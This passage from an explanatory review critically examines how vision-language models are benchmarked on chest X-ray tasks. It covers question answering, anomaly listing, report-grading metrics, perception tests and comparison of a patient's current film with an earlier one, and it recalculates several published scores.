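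The older models scored lower on Li and colleagues' questions than on Fan and colleagues', although both teams drew on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. ChestX-Reasoner got 80% of Fan and colleagues' yes-or-no questions right, but scored 8 to 13 points lower on Li and colleagues'. The gap was larger for CheXagent. On combinations, Fan and colleagues found it comparable with ChestX-Reasoner, which scored 78.5%. But if CX-Mind led CheXagent by 63.5 points on Li and colleagues' combinations, CheXagent can't have averaged more than 36.5% on them, not far above guessing.

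A model's ability to read films doesn't change that much between tests. Prompt wording, the choice of wrong options and the method of extracting answers could all contribute to the difference in scores, and CheXagent may have followed Li and colleagues' instructions poorly. Each team had also trained its own model on questions built like those in its test. Accuracy on "combination questions" therefore means little unless the question set is named, and a ranking from one paper may not hold in another.

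### ReXVQA and its three residents

ReXVQA is much larger than either test, with about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. GPT-4o wrote the questions and was not among the eight models that Pal and colleagues tested. Each model received all the available views of the chest and had to explain its choice, but only the choice counted towards accuracy.

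The questions cover five skills. Almost three quarters of the benchmark is made up of presence questions (about findings that are on the film) and negation questions (about findings that are not). The rest concern differential diagnosis (which disease best explains the findings), location, and geometric information such as measurements. In one sample question, the correct answer was mild scarring at the base of the left lung. Radiologists chose it, but three of the models chose effusion or consolidation.

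Pal and colleagues keep 41,007 of the questions private. MedGemma, a small medical VLM from Google, did best on this set, with a published overall accuracy of 83.24%. Janus-Pro-7B came second with 66.56% and Gemini 1.5 Pro fifth with 63.31%. The last two rows of this table are recalculated from the scores for each skill.

| Skill | Private test questions | MedGemma | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Janus-Pro-7B |
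|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 15,408 | 85.0% | 85.7% | 75.7% |
| Presence | 14,452 | 85.2% | 62.2% | 60.7% |
| Differential diagnosis | 8,585 | 76.7% | 62.2% | 56.3% |
| Location | 2,383 | 83.5% | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| Geometric information | 179 | 80.5% | 46.9% | 75.4% |
| Plain mean of the five skills | | 82.2% | 63.3% | 66.6% |
| Share of all questions correct | 41,007 | 83.2% | 70.8% | 65.7% |

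The published overall figures mix two methods. MedGemma's is the share of all questions it answered correctly. For the other seven models, it is the plain mean of their scores on the five skills, which gives 179 geometric questions as much weight as 15,408 negation questions. MedGemma leads by either method, but the next four models rank Janus-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL, Eagle2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro by the plain mean, and in the reverse order by the share of questions correct. Using the share of questions correct for every model reduces MedGemma's lead over the runner-up from the published 16.7 points to 12.4.

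The gap between negation and presence is also odd, because a radiologist who can tell that a finding is absent can usually tell when it is present. Gemini 1.5 Pro was slightly better than MedGemma on negation but 23 points worse on presence, and Phi-3.5, a small general model, scored 79.5% on negation and 36.4% on presence. One possible explanation is that reports rule out the same few findings so often that a model can guess which one the question's author took from the report. A text-only model has since topped ReXVQA, a result that supports this explanation and is discussed in the section on image dependence.

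Pal and colleagues also gave 200 randomly sampled cases to three radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty. MedGemma scored 83.84%, and the residents scored 77.27%, 69.70% and 65.66%. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model, scored 77.78%, about the same as the best resident. Pal and colleagues call this the first time AI consistently exceeded expert human evaluation in reading chest X-rays.

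MedGemma's lead over the best resident may be due to chance. All the percentages fit a total of 198 scored questions, not 200, of which MedGemma got 166 right and the best resident 153. By the usual test for paired answers, that difference of 13 is statistically significant if there were at most 43 questions that only one of the two got right. If their errors were unrelated, there would have been about 62, too many for the difference to be significant. The lead over the two weaker residents is large enough that chance is not a concern, but none of the three residents was a fully trained radiologist.

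A further difficulty is that GPT-4o extracted the reference answers from another radiologist's report. Pal and colleagues found that the residents agreed strongly with one another and less with the models, but the residents scored only 66–77%. On some questions, they may have agreed on a reasonable answer that didn't match the report. Having a panel review the questions that all three residents "missed" would show how often that happened.

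Three readers are also too few to represent their profession. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three human readers scored 58.8%, 73.8% and 81.3% on the same 80 items, and their majority answer scored 76.3%. Google's Gemma-4-26B scored 69.0%, but on only 71 of the items, and MedGemma-1.5-4B scored 66.3% on all 80. Both models scored higher than one reader and lower than the other two, so choosing three different readers could have changed whether humans or models appeared better.

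### What a positive answer is worth

Accuracy on a test with a balanced mix of films is a poor guide to how far a doctor can trust a "yes", because that depends on the *prevalence* of the disease, the share of patients who have it. Suppose a model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity for some finding reads 1,000 films.

| | Half the films show the finding | 2% of the films show the finding |
|---|---|---|
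| Films with the finding | 500 | 20 |
| Correct "yes" answers | 400 | 16 |
| False alarms | 100 | 196 |
| Share of "yes" answers that are right | 80% | 7.5% |

The model is equally good in both columns. In the right-hand one, it has so many normal films on which to make mistakes that the false alarms swamp the correct detections. The general formula for the share of positive answers that are right, the *positive predictive value*, is

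PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A negative answer is more likely to be right when the disease is rarer. At 2% prevalence, 784 of the 788 negative answers (99.5%) are right, but assuming that none of the 1,000 patients has the disease would already be correct for 98% of them. At this prevalence and the same sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of about 98.4% for even half of its positive answers to be right.

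A yes-or-no accuracy of 80%, like ChestX-Reasoner's, isn't enough to calculate a PPV for any hospital, because many combinations of sensitivity and specificity can produce it. Multiple-choice accuracy is even less useful for this. When every option is a finding, as in the examples above, the model can't answer "none of these" and so can't raise a false alarm on a normal film.

### Ten thousand films and one finding

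Pneumothorax detection is a practical example of these distinctions. In *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* (2026), researchers in İzmir, Turkey, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on 10,675 films from the SIIM collection, which is also a source for RadRBench-CXR. Radiologists had outlined a pneumothorax on 2,379 of the films (22.3%). The researchers gave each model the image and asked it to return only 1 if a pneumothorax was "present or strongly suspected" or 0 if not. When a model returned anything else, they repeated the request. If that failed, they resubmitted the film in a separate batch and checked the answer by hand.

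All three models had a specificity above 90% but missed most pneumothoraces. Sensitivity ranged from 17% to 20% for small ones, 16% to 25% for medium ones and 19% to 36% for large ones. Gemini 2 Pro had the best overall accuracy, 79%, but a program that always answered 0 (no pneumothorax) would have scored 77.7%. Gemini's accuracy and its specificity of 95% imply a sensitivity of roughly 23% and a balanced accuracy of about 59%.

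The accuracies for each size are even more misleading. For large pneumothoraces they were 98–99%, although the models found at most 36% of these cases. The published numbers fit a calculation that counts every film without a large pneumothorax as correct, including false alarms. Only 238 films had a large pneumothorax, so a model that never found one would score 97.8% by that method.

The researchers conclude that the models are unsafe for ruling out a pneumothorax but may help to confirm one, because of their high specificity. The second claim is doubtful once prevalence is taken into account. Gemini's figures imply that about 57% of its positive answers on these films were right. In a hospital where 2% of films showed a pneumothorax, fewer than one in ten would be right, so a specificity of 95% is low for confirming a rare disease.

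Some of the poor sensitivity may come from the set-up. The models were told to answer 1 only if a pneumothorax was present or strongly suspected, which discourages positive answers in doubtful cases, and they had no room to write out their reasoning. The researchers cite an earlier evaluation of ChatGPT, on only 200 patients, that found a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 89% for pneumothorax. They also cite software built for the task, which did far better on films from several hospitals. Its area under the curve was 0.91–0.98, meaning that it scored a random film with a pneumothorax higher than a random film without one 91–98% of the time.

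### Scores of newer models

The İzmir team queried its three models in October and November 2025, and none is current. *Sage-Med* (2026), a report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compares several generations of OpenAI's models on VQA-RAD, an older set of questions about radiology images. GPT-4o, which Fan and colleagues used for comparison, scored 64.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 74.6%, and GPT-6.2-Sol, from late 2026, scored 79.6%. The laboratory's own Sage-Med-Preview scored 76.5%.

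However, VQA-RAD also covers other parts of the body, and Pal and colleagues describe its 3,515 questions, on only 315 images, as mainly basic ones about anatomy. The gain makes it likely that newer general models would also beat GPT-4o's scores on RadRBench-CXR, but by an unknown margin. The largest general models had not overtaken every specialist model. Hulu-Med-235B, an open medical model, scored 85.6% on VQA-RAD, six points more than GPT-6.2-Sol. The Shanghai researchers suggest that such differences between model families come from their training data, and Hulu-Med's includes radiology questions. But across 45 public medical benchmarks, GPT-6.2-Sol averaged 71.5% and Hulu-Med-235B 59.8%.

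For the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (July 2026), the company Harrison.ai tested models on closed questions written by a language model. CheXOne-Reasoning, a specialist model that reads only chest X-rays, answered 77.6% of the chest questions correctly. Harrison.ai describes this as competitive with GPT-5.4, a general model, but below its own model, Harrison.Rad 1.5. The company has an interest in this result and also chose the questions. Scores varied widely with the type of question, even for a single model. Across all body parts, Claude Opus 4.7 ranged from 56.6% on one type to 77.3% on another.

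Small open models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, still vary widely in performance. *Sage-Med* includes results on ChestAgentBench, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. Among general models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, InternVL3.5-8B scored 69.0%, Qwen3-VL-8B 54.8% and LLaVA-OneVision-7B 30.4%. Size and release date are evidently poor predictors of how well a small model reads chest X-rays.

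The Shanghai comparison also tests whether writing a reasoning trace helps. Qwen3-VL comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Thinking version, which reasons first. On VQA-RAD, the Thinking version scored lower than the Instruct version at both sizes, with 61.0% against 62.5% at 8 billion parameters and 64.1% against 68.3% at 32 billion. Over 22 benchmarks of medical image perception, general models that reason averaged 48.1% and those that don't averaged 47.6%, whereas on text-based medical questions the reasoning models were clearly ahead. This is what one would expect if most errors on image questions happen because the model fails to see a finding, such as the thin line of a pneumothorax, since it can't reason about a finding it hasn't detected.

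## Anomaly detection: listing every abnormality without options

In RadRBench-CXR, *anomaly detection* means listing every abnormal finding on a film without being given options. In machine learning, the term usually means learning what typical data look like and flagging anything that doesn't fit. A program trained only on normal chest films might flag a film that showed an effusion or one that was upside down, and it wouldn't have to name the problem. Researchers also use "detection" for drawing a box around each abnormality. RadRBench-CXR requires the name of each finding but not its position, so a model gets credit for "pleural effusion" even if it has mistaken some other shadow for the fluid.

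### What changes without options

The model first has to decide what counts as a finding. For one X-ray in Fan and colleagues' paper, the reference answer is "enlarged cardiomediastinum, lung opacity, edema, atelectasis, support devices". Edema and atelectasis both cause lung opacity, so a radiologist who had named them might not list the opacity separately. ChestX-Reasoner, which was trained on answers in this vocabulary, listed everything except the enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widened outline of the heart and mediastinum. GPT-4o reported two artificial shoulder joints and no consolidation, effusion or pneumothorax. Unfamiliar vocabulary can't fully explain its answer, because it didn't mention the patient's tubes either.

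The model also has to decide when to stop listing findings. Each extra item could be correct or a false alarm, and the scoring rule determines how likely an item must be to be worth adding. F1 is twice the number of correct findings, divided by the number of findings in the model's list plus the number in the reference answer. Another item therefore adds 1 to the denominator and, if correct, 2 to the numerator. On average, this raises the score if the item's chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.6 gains by adding any finding that is more than 30% likely to be present. A radiologist who reported findings on such weak evidence would send many patients for needless tests.

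### How RaTEScore works

Fan and colleagues score the free-text answers with RaTEScore, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced to compare radiology reports. The calculation has five steps.

1. A language-processing model picks out the medical terms, or *entities*, in the model's answer and in the reference answer.
2. It assigns each entity one of five types: anatomy, abnormality, disease, non-abnormality or non-disease. The last two are for negated terms. "Pleural effusion" is an abnormality in "small pleural effusion" but a non-abnormality in "no evidence of pleural effusion".
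3. A second model, BioLORD, turns each entity's name into a list of numbers, and a program uses these to measure how similar two names are. Identical names have a similarity of 1, and synonyms should come close. The program pairs each entity in the answer with the most similar name in the reference answer.
4. If the paired entities have different types, the program multiplies their similarity by a penalty factor. This is how negation lowers the score.
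5. The program takes a weighted average of the similarities, in which a pair of abnormalities counts for more than a pair of non-abnormalities. It then repeats the pairing in the other direction, starting from the reference answer, and combines the two averages a and b into 2ab / (a + b).

The first average falls when a model reports false findings, and the second falls when it misses real ones. Zhao and colleagues chose the weights and the penalty to fit human ratings. Matching by meaning is an advantage over older scores, which count shared words and so penalise "heart enlargement" when the reference uses "cardiomegaly". *RadSight* (2026) notes this problem in explaining its use of RaTEScore.

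Suppose the reference answer for the invented 72-year-old patient is "cardiomegaly, edema, pleural effusion" and a model answers "enlarged heart, pleural effusion, pneumothorax". The model has paraphrased cardiomegaly, missed the edema and added a pneumothorax that is not in the reference. The similarities in this table are also invented, and every pair has the same weight for simplicity.

| Starting from | Entity | Closest name on the other side | Similarity |
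|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | Enlarged heart | Cardiomegaly | 0.90 |
| Model's answer | Pleural effusion | Pleural effusion | 1.00 |
| Model's answer | Pneumothorax | Pleural effusion | 0.60 |
| Reference answer | Cardiomegaly | Enlarged heart | 0.90 |
| Reference answer | Edema | Pleural effusion | 0.50 |
| Reference answer | Pleural effusion | Pleural effusion | 1.00 |

The two averages, 0.83 and 0.80, combine to a RaTEScore of 0.82. A radiologist counting two correct findings, one invented and one missed would get an F1 of 0.67. RaTEScore is higher because it has no minimum similarity for a match, so the invented pneumothorax scores 0.60 for resembling an effusion, and the missed edema scores 0.50. Leaving out the pneumothorax would raise the RaTEScore only from 0.82 to 0.87.

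If the model writes "no pleural effusion" instead and the penalty factor is 0.4, the effusion's similarity drops from 1.00 to 0.40 in both directions. The edema's similarity drops from 0.50 to 0.20 because its closest match is now a negated term. The total is still 0.56, although the model has identified only one of the three findings and denied another.

The real calculation also depends on finding the entities correctly, which is difficult. The model that does this had an F1 of 0.571 on Zhao and colleagues' test sentences. In another of their tests, a language model rewrote 847 reports twice, once with synonyms and once with the opposite meaning. RaTEScore was higher for the synonymous version in 67.0% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This was the best result of the eight metrics compared.

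### The RadRBench-CXR scores for anomaly detection

Fan and colleagues reported these scores in 2025.

| Model | RaTEScore |
|---|---|
| ChestX-Reasoner | 0.621 (95% interval 0.608–0.633) |
| CheXagent | 0.529 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 0.419 |
| GPT-4o | 0.396 |
| Qwen2VL-72B | 0.372 |

Wrong answers also earn partial credit, so GPT-4o's score of 0.396 doesn't mean it found 40% of the abnormalities. A baseline score for giving the same answer for every film, such as "lung opacity, support devices", would help readers interpret this result, but Fan and colleagues don't report one.

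ChestX-Reasoner's lead is also hard to interpret because, in the last stage of training, Fan and colleagues used RaTEScore, the metric that the benchmark reports, as the reward for open-ended answers. The model may have become better at finding abnormalities, better at writing the kind of list that RaTEScore favours, or both.

LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a small general-purpose model, scored 0.023 higher than GPT-4o. Better perception is unlikely to explain the gap, because GPT-4o beat it on all three kinds of diagnosis question. Sampling error is also unlikely to explain it, assuming both models' intervals are about as wide as ChestX-Reasoner's.

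Answer style is a more plausible explanation, because RaTEScore can penalise a model for being thorough. The reference answers in this task list only what is present, but GPT-4o's answer to the sample question also listed three absent findings. Suppose a model names all three of the invented patient's findings and correctly adds "no pneumothorax, no consolidation". RaTEScore has to match each negated term to something in the reference answer. With a similarity of 0.60 times a penalty of 0.4, each term scores 0.24, and the total falls from 1 to 0.82, the same as for the answer that missed the edema and invented a pneumothorax. The real loss is probably smaller, since RaTEScore gives negated terms less weight.

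GPT-4o's sample answer would score badly under any metric, so style can't fully explain why it ranks below LLaVA-NeXT-8B. To separate style from accuracy, researchers could convert every model's answer to the benchmark's labels, remove the negated findings and score the lists again. If GPT-4o then overtook LLaVA-NeXT-8B, the original order would have been due to style.

### Other ways to grade free text

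Many other metrics compare a model's report with a radiologist's. CheXbert F1 reduces both texts to 14 labels and compares those. RadGraph F1 turns each text into a network of entities and the relations between them, such as an opacity and its location, and measures the overlap. *GREEN* (2024) introduced a language model that sorts errors into six types and labels each one as clinically significant or not. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model to find errors, but weights them on a finer scale of severity.

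To decide which metric to trust, researchers compare the scores with radiologists' judgements. The usual test set, ReXVal, has 50 chest X-ray studies with four candidate reports each, and six radiologists counted the errors in every report. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, checked how often each metric preferred the same report as the radiologists when two reports described the same film; guessing would give 50%. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, had radiologists look at the films themselves and decide whether 970 generated reports, ten for each of 97 studies, were clinically acceptable. They measured the correlation between these decisions and each metric, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

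| Metric | Same preference as radiologists (Schwartz and colleagues) | Correlation with acceptability (Kontogeorgis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 76.9% | Not tested |
| GREEN | 73.9% | 0.700 |
| RaTEScore | Not listed | 0.402 |
| RadGraph F1 | 65.3% | 0.372 |
| CheXbert F1 | 59.3% | −0.126 |

GREEN did much better than RadGraph F1 and CheXbert F1 in both studies. CheXbert F1's negative correlation is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the metric tracks acceptability. Kontogeorgis and colleagues averaged the ten reports for each X-ray study before computing GREEN's high correlation, so it shows that GREEN can identify films the model handled badly, not that it can pick the best of ten reports on one film.

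Other tests have found weaker agreement. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RadEval*, had radiologists mark errors in 624 generated reports. A good metric's score should fall as significant errors increase, so the ideal correlation is −1. GREEN had a correlation of −0.183, the best of the nine metrics in their overall comparison. RadGraph F1's correlation was close to zero (−0.011), and CheXbert F1's was 0.074, meaning that its scores tended to be slightly higher for reports with more errors.

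Report length can make a metric seem to agree with radiologists more than it does. When Schwartz and colleagues pooled the ReXVal reports for all films, they found a correlation of 0.546 between a report's length and its number of errors. A metric that only gave longer reports lower scores would therefore appear to agree with radiologists. This may inflate the usual figures for ReXVal, such as the correlations of 0.640 for GREEN and 0.527 for RaTEScore in *RadReason* (2025). Schwartz and colleagues removed differences between films by comparing only reports on the same film.

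How well a metric agrees with radiologists also depends on the type of error. On same-film comparisons, RadGraph F1 agreed with them about invented findings 67.2% of the time but about missed findings only 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing. CheXbert F1 did better on missed findings (63.6%) than on invented ones (56.2%). Xu and colleagues also found that CheXbert F1 correlated more strongly with missed findings (−0.503) than GREEN did (−0.250). A metric that ranks whole reports poorly may therefore still be useful for a task that depends largely on completeness.

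*Ran Score*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), extends the label approach to 21 findings. A language model extracts the findings from the generated and reference reports, and the score is the macro F1 between them. The extraction reached a macro F1 of 0.956 against the majority labels of six radiologists, but on the same 300 reports the researchers used to refine the model's instructions. The best of seven report-writing models scored only 0.333.

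Zhang and colleagues offer less evidence that Ran Score agrees with radiologists about the quality of reports. Senior radiologists reviewed 50 reports from each model and broadly agreed with Ran Score's ranking, but they placed R2GenGPT above Libra, while Ran Score places Libra higher. The radiologists' order is closer to the ranking by micro F1, which pools all findings and so gives common ones more influence. Still, such a score would suit RadRBench-CXR, because the benchmark's reference answers are already lists of labels. It would give no partial credit for calling an effusion a pneumothorax, and it could ignore correct statements about absent findings.

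All these metrics rely on the radiologist's report being right. In Kontogeorgis and colleagues' study, the radiologists judged 30 of the 97 original reports clinically unacceptable. Schwartz and colleagues designed RadRef to avoid this dependence by comparing a report with what other VLMs detect on the film. Excluding ties, it matched the radiologists' preference in 73.1% of same-film comparisons, close to GREEN. Ties were common, and including them lowers the figure to 64.3%. RadRef can also repeat the mistakes of the VLMs it uses.

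### Why some errors should cost more

A large pneumothorax can compress the heart and the other lung, and the patient may need a chest drain at once. An old, healed rib fracture usually needs no treatment. Missing either one lowers F1 by the same amount. RaTEScore also weights them equally, because its weights depend on an entity's type and both findings are abnormalities.

In CRIMSON, a language model assigns each abnormal finding a weight according to a guideline that Baharoon and colleagues developed with chest radiologists.

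| Severity | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1.0 | Tension pneumothorax |
| Affects treatment but not urgent | 0.5 | Moderate pleural effusion |
| Minor but worth recording | 0.25 | Correctly placed tube |
| Expected or harmless | 0 | Age-related wear of the spine |

In simplified form, the score is

(weight of correct findings − weight of invented findings) / weight of all findings in the reference report

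Suppose a film shows a tension pneumothorax (weight 1), a moderate effusion (0.5) and an old rib fracture that counts as minor (0.25), for a total weight of 1.75. A model that misses only the fracture scores 1.5 / 1.75, or 0.86. A model that misses only the pneumothorax scores 0.75 / 1.75, or 0.43. F1 would be 0.80 for both.

An empty list scores 0 on this film, and a model whose invented findings outweigh its correct ones gets a negative score. Inventing an urgent finding lowers the score as much as missing one. For example, a model that lists all three findings correctly but adds a second urgent one that isn't there also scores 0.43. Whether the penalties should be equal depends on how the hospital uses the model. If a radiologist checks every report, a false alarm may take only a minute to dismiss, whereas an omission may go unnoticed.

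Severity weights can also depend on the patient. Calcium in the wall of the aorta is expected in a 75-year-old and has a weight of 0, but in a 25-year-old it may affect treatment. The sample questions in RadRBench-CXR don't include patient details such as age, and the reference answers don't record whether a pneumothorax is large or small. Severity weights for this task would therefore need more information than the labels contain.

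Some of CRIMSON's scoring choices are debatable. A finding with the wrong location still earns partial credit because it directs the radiologist's attention to a real problem. An urgent finding placed on the wrong side of the chest gets two-thirds credit, which seems generous if someone might act on the report without checking the X-ray. The language model's severity ratings are also imperfect. When the model and a radiologist identified the same error, they agreed on its severity in 75–82% of cases, depending on the radiologist.

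There is modest evidence that weighting errors by severity improves agreement with radiologists. On ReXVal, Baharoon and colleagues found correlations of 0.72–0.74 between CRIMSON's simple error count and the radiologists' count of significant errors. Weighting the errors raised the correlations to 0.77–0.80. However, CRIMSON's final score had correlations of 0.61–0.71, about the same as GREEN's 0.62–0.70. ReXVal isn't an ideal test of severity weights, since the radiologists' count treats all significant errors equally.

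Baharoon and colleagues also wrote 30 test cases in which three chest radiologists agreed on how the reports should rank. CRIMSON ranked all 30 correctly, GREEN 10, RaTEScore 8 and RadGraph F1 5. The cases illustrate the principles behind CRIMSON, so its perfect result is unsurprising. Some of the scoring rules also put other metrics at a disadvantage. For example, when the radiologists considered two reports equivalent, a metric had to score them within 0.01 of each other. RaTEScore failed all three paraphrase cases, perhaps because the similarity it assigns to synonyms is high but seldom exactly 1.

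### CheXpercept and the perception of abnormalities

Even a perfect metric for lists can't distinguish a model that detected an abnormality on the film from one that only guessed its name. *CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests this with outlines drawn on the film. The benchmark's 10,400 questions about 2,100 films cover cardiomegaly, pneumonia, atelectasis, opacity, consolidation, edema and effusion. Software produced the outlines, and six medical experts selected the accurate ones and checked the final questions.

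The test has up to four stages. The model first answers whether a finding is present. It then receives an outline of the abnormal area and judges whether the outline needs major revision. If so, the model chooses from a set of coloured points where the outline should expand and contract, and picks the best of four corrected versions. Finally, it describes how widely the abnormality has spread, its location among 20 regions of the lungs, how much of the lung it covers and which side is worse. To pass a stage with several questions, the model must answer all of them correctly.

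Choi and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1-pro and five medical models. They scored each stage in two ways. In the stricter method, a mistake at one stage also counted as a failure at every later stage. In the other, they replaced the model's mistakes with the correct answers before it continued.

| Stage | Best score, mistakes carried forward | Best score, mistakes corrected |
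|---|---|---|
| Is the finding present? | 92.2% (Qwen3.6-27B) | Same |
| Does the outline need major revision? | 53.5% (Gemini-3.1-pro) | 57.1% (Gemini-3.1-pro) |
| Correct the outline | 8.1% (Gemini-3.1-pro) | 10.9% (Gemini-3.1-pro) |
| Describe the abnormality | 13.4% (GPT-5.4) | 35.3% (Gemini-3.1-pro) |

A program that always answered yes would score 66.7% on the first stage, because two-thirds of the films show the finding. MedGemma1.5-4B scored 66.8% this way, answering yes even when the finding was absent. The best models did much better. Qwen3.6-27B's results imply a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of 85%.

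The second stage provides the clearest evidence that the models perceive images poorly. Half of the outlines were wrong, so guessing would score 50%, and even the best model did little better. The models could usually identify that a film showed an effusion, for example, but not whether an outline fitted it.

The very low scores for the last two stages exaggerate the problem, because one wrong answer fails the whole stage. With earlier mistakes corrected, Gemini-3.1-pro was right about the spread of the abnormality 75% of the time, its location 57%, its extent 80% and the worse side 88%. If these answers were independent, it would get all four right about 30% of the time, close to its actual 35.3%. GPT-5.4 chose the best corrected outline 69.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but found all the points where the outline should expand in 22.1% of cases. These results suggest that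 the models can roughly locate an abnormality but are imprecise about its edges.

Medical models had no advantage in the later stages. Hulu-Med-32B nearly matched Qwen3.6-27B at recognising that a finding was present (91.4%), but even with mistakes corrected, it passed the description stage only 4.6% of the time, against 16.0% for Qwen3.6-27B. Choi and colleagues suspect that medical training teaches models the patterns of medical text more than it improves their vision. They add that it may make models worse at following instructions, which would lower their scores on an unfamiliar test with coloured points and outlines. If the first explanation is right, a medical model could do well at listing findings in RadRBench-CXR without having better vision than a general model.

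CheXpercept has no questions about pneumothorax, because Choi and colleagues could include only findings that software can outline reliably. It therefore does not test whether models can perceive one of the most dangerous findings on a chest X-ray.

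## Comparison with a prior film

Imprecision about an abnormality's edges matters more when the task is to judge whether it has grown. The temporal comparison questions in RadRBench-CXR name the finding, so the model doesn't have to discover it, but must still decide whether a difference between the two films comes from the disease.

### Why two films differ

Two films can look different even when the disease hasn't changed. For example, the patient's position affects how an effusion looks and how wide the heart's shadow is.

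The depth of the patient's breath also matters. After a shallow breath, the diaphragm sits higher and the vessels at the bottom of the lungs crowd together. This makes the lung bases look whiter, which a reader can mistake for worsening edema or atelectasis. The heart also looks wider relative to the chest. Suppose it measures 14 cm across in a 29 cm chest after a deep breath, and 14.5 cm in a 28 cm chest after a shallow one. The cardiothoracic ratio rises from 48% to 52%, so a reader could mistake a normal heart for cardiomegaly. A radiologist can check for this by counting the ribs visible above the diaphragm on each film.

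Exposure and image processing change how white the lungs appear. Digital systems correct much of the difference automatically, but two machines may still show the same chest differently, and a slightly whiter film can look like early edema.

These differences may also give a model a shortcut. Patients who deteriorate are more likely to have their next film taken in bed, so a change from an upright film to a bedside one is a clue that the patient is worse. A model that had learned this could often answer "worsened" correctly without comparing the lungs.

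Findings in the same patient can also change in different directions. One sample question from Fan and colleagues is about the progression of edema. According to the reasoning that GPT-4o derived from the report, the heart had become smaller since the prior film, but the effusions had grown slightly and the edema was slightly worse. A model that judged the patient's overall condition from the heart would choose the wrong option. ChestX-Reasoner chose "worsening". GPT-4o, answering from the films, wrote that the lungs looked clearer and chose "improving". (The reference answer printed with this example is a list of findings that belongs to another question, but the derived reasoning ends with "worsening".)

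A single finding can improve in one region and worsen in another, as when pneumonia clears from the right lung and spreads in the left. For *CheXTemporal*, Prakash, Gao and colleagues (2026) had radiologists label each affected region separately. The finding occupied at least two regions in 461 cases, and the regions had different labels in 251 of these. RadRBench-CXR has no option for a mixed answer, so its reference answer must give a single direction for such a case.

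### The RadRBench-CXR scores for temporal comparison

Guessing among three options scores 33.3%. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers if there were 62 questions | Rescaled for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-Reasoner | 66.1% (95% interval 53.7–77.8%) | 41 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 48.4% | 30 | 23% |
| MedDr-40B | 38.7% | 24 | 8% |

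Fan and colleagues don't state how many temporal questions they used, but the number was probably about 62. Each of the three scores matches a whole number divided by 62, and no smaller number of questions could produce all three. CheXbench, the source of the question format, has exactly 62 temporal questions, also from MS-CXR-T. The width of ChestX-Reasoner's interval is also consistent with this number.

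The test has only 62 questions, so each is worth 1.6 percentage points. MedDr-40B, a medical model, got about three more questions right than guessing would on average, a difference that could easily be luck. DeepSeek-VL-7B had the highest score of the general models, at 48.4%, so GPT-4o scored no higher than that. ChestX-Reasoner got 11 more questions right than DeepSeek-VL-7B, but even that lead would be on the border of statistical significance if the two models' errors were unrelated. ChestX-Reasoner and CheXagent had similar scores, and the test is too small to rank them.

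### How often radiologists agree about change

Prakash and colleagues built CheXTemporal to obtain labels from the films rather than from reports. They paired frontal films of 197 patients from CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and a third collection, ReXGradient, matching each film with the patient's most recent earlier one. They used the reports to choose which findings to ask about, but the readers who judged the change never saw the reports.

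Seven physicians with radiology training did the main labelling. Each saw the two films side by side with the name of one of 11 findings, drew boxes around up to five affected regions and gave each region a label. Boxes with the same number on both films marked the same region. Edema is too diffuse to box, so they gave it only a label. They produced 1,787 labels and 3,420 boxes.

There are five labels instead of three. "New" and "resolved" apply when a finding has appeared or disappeared, and "worse", "stable" and "improved" apply when it is present on both films. The distinction matters because a new pneumothorax may call for different action from one that has grown slightly since yesterday.

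Only one physician labelled each case for the dataset, so Prakash and colleagues had a second reader relabel 415 cases without seeing the first labels. In 305 of these, each reader gave a single label. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages for those 305 cases.

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 167 | 54.8% |
| One reader chose "stable", the other a change | 108 | 35% |
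| Different labels, same direction (such as "new" and "worse") | 19 | 6% |
| Opposite directions | 11 | 3.6% |

The readers' main difficulty was deciding whether there had been any change, which accounted for 78% of all disagreements. They seldom disagreed about the direction of a change.

Cohen's κ was 0.339. This implies a chance agreement of about 32%, so the actual agreement of 54.8% is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The lowest κ for the presence of a finding in REVEAL-CXR was 0.484, although those radiologists had seen suggested labels. A weighted κ, which penalises near misses less than opposite answers, was 0.504 for CheXTemporal.

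This disagreement limits how well a model can score by reading the films correctly. Suppose both readers are equally accurate and make independent errors. If their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other four labels, an agreement of 54.8% implies that each reader is right about 73% of the time. If each case has only one plausible wrong label, the figure is about 65%. A perfect model would then score only 65–73% against one reader's labels, because the remaining labels would be wrong. If difficult films mislead both readers in the same way, the maximum is lower still. A model that scored 90% on such a test would have learned to reproduce that reader's habits, including the mistakes.

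If "new" is merged with "worse" and "resolved" with "improved", the categories are close to RadRBench-CXR's three options, and the two readers agree on about 61% of the cases. ChestX-Reasoner's accuracy is slightly higher, at 66.1%, but this doesn't show that it is better than a radiologist, because the films and the source of the labels are different and the interval around its accuracy runs from 54% to 78%.

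Asking only whether a film shows deterioration would give more reliable reference answers. When Prakash and colleagues counted only whether each reader had chosen "worse" or "new", κ rose to 0.544, compared with 0.326 when they counted only whether each had chosen "stable". A benchmark could therefore test more reliably whether a model notices deterioration than whether it recognises stability.

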